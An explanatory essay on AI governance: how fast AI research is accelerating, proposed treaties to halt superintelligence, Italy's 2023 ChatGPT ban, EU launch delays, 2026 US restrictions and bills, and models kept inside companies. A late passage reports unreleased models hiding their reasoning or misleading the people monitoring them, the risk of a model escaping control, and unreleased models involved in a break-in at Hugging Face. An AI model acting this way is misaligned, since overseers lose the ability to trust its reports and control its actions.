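Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to the calculated figure, but people judge speed-ups badly. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The square root used in the calculation is also an assumption, and other weights would give quite different figures.

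If the formula is roughly right, limits on computing power would still slow progress when AI does most of the research. Cutting E to a quarter would halve the pace of algorithmic progress. The AI researchers also run on chips, so if L fell to a quarter too, the pace would fall to a quarter.

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human help, less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may appear. Measurement can also come too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's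 early-warning threshold in July.

Fast progress makes a delay more valuable but also harder to maintain. Suppose a dangerous model would take 1,000 times as much computation as anyone could hide from inspectors. The computation required would have to halve almost ten times before a hidden project could build the model. That would take about 6.6 years if it halves every eight months, or 3.3 years if it halves every four. Slowing open research would lengthen both periods, which is why some proposals restrict research as well as computing power.

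Inspectors would also have less time to react. In the earlier two-player example, verification worked if each side could catch up before a rival's head start was worth anything, and faster progress leaves less time to catch up. But a pause in training could still allow people to use existing models. If those models can speed up safety research as much as they have sped up capability research, a year-long pause would achieve more now than it would have in 2023.

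### Proposals for an agreed halt

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. None of the leading laboratories did. In October 2025 the institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this would be safe and controllable. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement sets conditions for lifting the ban but does not explain how anyone would enforce it.

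Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, filled in those details the next month. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. It has four main parts:

- **Training.** Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, and monitor those above 10^22.
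- **Chips.** Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a facility that inspectors could monitor. Inspectors would also track the production of new chips.
- **Research.** Members would prohibit work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.
- **Enforcement.** Members could impose sanctions on countries that threaten the agreement and, as a last resort, sabotage or destroy their AI hardware.

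The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. At 35 percent of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take nearly six years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could hardly break the training limit. But someone could try to link many small clusters in secret, and better algorithms would make each one more useful. According to the draft, these measures would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted them at once, but advances in AI could weaken them and the political will does not yet exist.

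The most common objection is that rivals would cheat. Large training runs are easier to find than most of the things that past bans failed to stop, and a country that agrees to inspections can inspect its rivals in return. The ban on research would be the hardest part to verify, since a few people with a good idea don't need a data centre until they test it. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows how badly a treaty without inspections can fail. The draft relies partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to avoid the same failure.

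A halt would also concentrate power. Governments that control the world's chips could use that control against their opponents or exempt their own projects. Countries without advanced AI could resent the arrangement, as many resent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for letting five members keep their weapons. Aguirre answers that superhuman AI would give a few private interests vast power. Both dangers are real, and the danger from a halt depends heavily on who appoints the inspectors and whether they can enter American and Chinese government facilities.

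Barnett and colleagues stress that slowing AI would delay medical advances that could save lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in about 6 million more deaths. With a world population of about 8 billion, a year's delay would save more lives than that in expectation if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.075 percentage points, which is a small reduction to anyone who takes the danger seriously. The objection is much stronger for people who think that a pause would not make AI any safer, or who put the risk of extinction close to zero.

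A pause might also end in a sudden jump. If factories kept making chips while nobody could train larger models, developers could use the whole stockpile as soon as the pause ended. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, so a one-year pause could be followed by that much growth all at once, with less chance to notice problems along the way. Negotiators could reduce the jump by also limiting chip production, or by raising the training limit gradually. Even without these measures, developers would not catch up fully at once, because they would still have to run the large experiments that the pause had prevented.

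## What rules have done to the deployment of AI

A company can finish an AI system and not release it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but held it back for testing until March 2023. Research can also continue when a regulator refuses a licence or customers ignore a product. Deployment is easier to police than training in one respect, because a company that wants customers has to tell people what it is selling.

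### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the personal data on which it trained ChatGPT. Italians lost access to the chatbot the next day. It returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had explained its use of data more fully, given people a way to object and asked Italian users to confirm their age.

Because the ban was sudden and covered one country, economists could use it as an experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared Italians with Austrians, French and Spaniards on four working days before the ban and four after it, and recorded whether each person had produced anything that day. Their method, called difference in differences,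 takes the change in Italy and subtracts the change elsewhere:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)

Anything that affected all four countries equally, such as the approach of Easter, cancels out.

On an average day, about 23 percent of the programmers produced something. The ban raised this by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so it probably did not cut the number of active programmers by more than about 4 percent. Italians did resolve fewer issues, GitHub's term for bug reports and requests. Less experienced programmers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 percent more likely to be active on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners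 faulty code that took time to repair, though they allow that it may just have been a distraction. They tested many outcomes, so a few could look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the rise in accepted changes remained significant, but the rise in activity became doubtful.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), a first draft since replaced by the 2024 paper, reported a much more dramatic fall of around 50 percent in Italian developers' output for two business days. The draft covered about 8,000 people and measured output by software releases, which are finished versions that others can download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 percent. Broader measures of their work showed no clear change, and users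 without an affiliation showed no change at all. A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), found an immediate fall of 8.7 percent in the productivity of Italian users. The evidence is too mixed to say whether the ban reduced programmers' output overall, and a few days cannot show what a long ban would do.

Many Italians looked for a way round the block, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that on the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher, on Google's 100-point scale, than expected from the trend in other EU countries. The average for the week was 21 points higher. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entrances to a network that conceals its users' locations, rose by about a tenth. Nobody has daily figures for VPN use, so the number of people who got round the block is unknown.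 If a quarter of ChatGPT's users did, a true fall in productivity of 12 percent would be measured as only 9 percent.

The ban did not cover GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, so programmers could also use that as a substitute. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's chatbot Bard as another, but Google had not yet opened it to Italians.

The accounting researcher Jeremy Bertomeu, in WashU Olin's *A cautionary tale* (2023), presents the ban as a warning to regulators who act without consulting anyone or weighing the costs. His criticism of the lack of notice is fair. But the halt lasted only four weeks, and OpenAI ended it by changing how it treated its users, as the authority had asked.

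### Late arrivals in the European Union

Companies have often launched AI products in the European Union months after launching them in the United States.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard (Google) | March 2023 | July 2023 | Nearly 4 months |
| Claude's website (Anthropic) | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | Nearly 18 months |
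| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| Sora, a video generator (OpenAI) | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

Law caused some of these delays. Ireland's privacy regulator said in June 2023 that Google had not answered its questions about Bard, and a year later it asked Meta to put off training models on Europeans' posts. Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. But the delays are only an upper limit on the effect of EU law. Apple also had to add European languages, and Britain waited as long as the EU for Sora although it had left the EU years earlier.

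All five delays ended. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and America on the same day in August 2025. Meta has imposed a longer restriction on some of its open-weight models. The licences for the versions of Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 that can interpret images exclude people and companies based in the EU, although Europeans may use products that others build with these models. This is a weak form of confinement, because anyone can pass on a copy of the model files.

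### Driverless taxis and chatbots for vulnerable people

On 10 August 2023 California's utilities commission allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In October a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, about eleven weeks after the commission's decision, the state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that the company had withheld information about the dragging.

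Cruise never restored its driverless service in San Francisco. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Waymo kept its permits, and its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 250,000 in April 2025. Regulators halted one company's service for good, but the technology kept spreading through a competitor with a better record. This is how licensing is supposed to work when regulators can distinguish safe operators from unsafe ones.

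Rules have mostly limited who can use chatbots or what they can be used for. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, but let licensed therapists use AI for paperwork. Some therapy apps blocked people in Illinois. The ban has no end date, but it does little to stop lonely or depressed people from confiding in general chatbots, which are close substitutes and are not presented as therapists.

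Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. Parents had sued it after teenagers' suicides, and legislators were threatening restrictions, so the company was partly responding to laws that had not yet passed. A milder California law, in effect since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and requires operators to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Both measures depend on knowing which users are children. Nobody has measured their effects as closely as economists measured those of Italy's ban.

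### American restrictions in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the American government restricted the most capable models themselves. On 2 June President Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit models for up to 30 days of government review before giving them to other trusted partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* notes that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

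Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked everyone to be sure of complying. DW reported that the government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after it was blocked. A government can therefore withdraw a model that people already use if it runs only on its maker's computers, but it could not have done the same to an open-weight model.

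The White House next asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. The limited preview began on 26 June, and the public got the model on 9 July, after government testing. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied that permission was necessary and said such decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

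These two restrictions lasted less than three weeks each. Access to models with strong hacking skills has been restricted for longer. Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose which organisations could use their models of this kind for cyber-defence. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the government had taken over the choice by July, though officials again called participation voluntary. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, officials finalised the testing rules in August but did not publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long the government holds models back, or on what grounds.

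### More users and more worry

People have still taken up AI in enormous numbers. OpenAI said in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, while ChatGPT had about 100 million in November 2023, less than three years earlier. Even countries that have kept ChatGPT out for years have chatbots; China, for example, has built its own.

A large total is little evidence about particular uses, however, because it would hardly change if every state banned AI therapy or if a dangerous model stayed in the laboratory.

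The public is using AI more but wants it to develop more slowly. In a poll reported in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. Someone can rely on today's chatbot and still want the government to inspect the next one.

### Powers to block a release

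The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document their models, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The act presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about half of what GPT-4 needed. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) explains that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, but losing access to the European market would probably cost it more.

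In the United States, proposals have become stricter within a few months. A September draft would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would let the government block dangerous models while leaving stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

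| Bill | Rule on release | Who tests models | Limits on capability growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Models must meet government standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval first | Independent organisations | No |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | No |

None of these proposals is law. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and they published its outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tested GPT-5.6, make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what they put into developing them. The center could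 also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

They think the bill's biggest problem is its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. At the pace METR reports, the length of the tasks models can complete would double five times in that period, from 27 hours to more than 800, or about five months of full-time work.

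### Models that stay inside the company

A ban on releasing a model does not stop its developer from using it to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. AI could therefore keep advancing at full speed while the public saw nothing new.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies already have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Many employees no longer believe that anyone can release these models safely, because the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced ones have hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There is also debate about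 a middle course of keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

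Anthropic's answer shows the weakness of the middle course, which is to confine a model to its developer. This protects the public from misuse by customers, but it gives little protection against a model that escapes its developer's control, and it lets fewer outsiders discover what the model does. Unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's worst incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a letter to Senate leaders, campaign groups therefore asked for independent examination of models before companies deploy them internally as well as externally (ARI 2026). The SAFE AI Act would require government testing at both points. The EU's act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which leaves room for dispute about whether it covers a model that never does.

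However, deployment helps pay for development. Developers use customers' fees to buy chips and attract investors, and customers find faults and uses that the developers' own staff missed. Cruise lost both benefits when the state suspended its permits, and its owner gave up about fourteen months later. American reactor builders similarly lost skill for lack of practice. A long ban on releases could therefore slow development a good deal, even if it did not restrict research.

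A short ban might do the opposite. Suppose a hypothetical company has 100,000 chips, of which 60,000 serve customers and 40,000 do research. If it withholds its new model and needs only 45,000 chips to serve customers with older models, it can move 15,000 to research, an increase of 37.5 percent. Research would slow down only later, when lost sales left the company with less money for new chips, and restrictions of 13 or 19 days are far too short for that to matter much. Withholding a model also prevents rivals from distilling it, which protects the developer's lead.

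Companies may even find ways to earn money from a model without releasing it. Mills reports that some people expect companies to keep frontier models internal and sell products for business, science and mathematics instead. Anthropic has already used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. If a company could sell a drug design or a piece of software that such a model produced, the revenue could fund the next model without customers ever using the first one directly.
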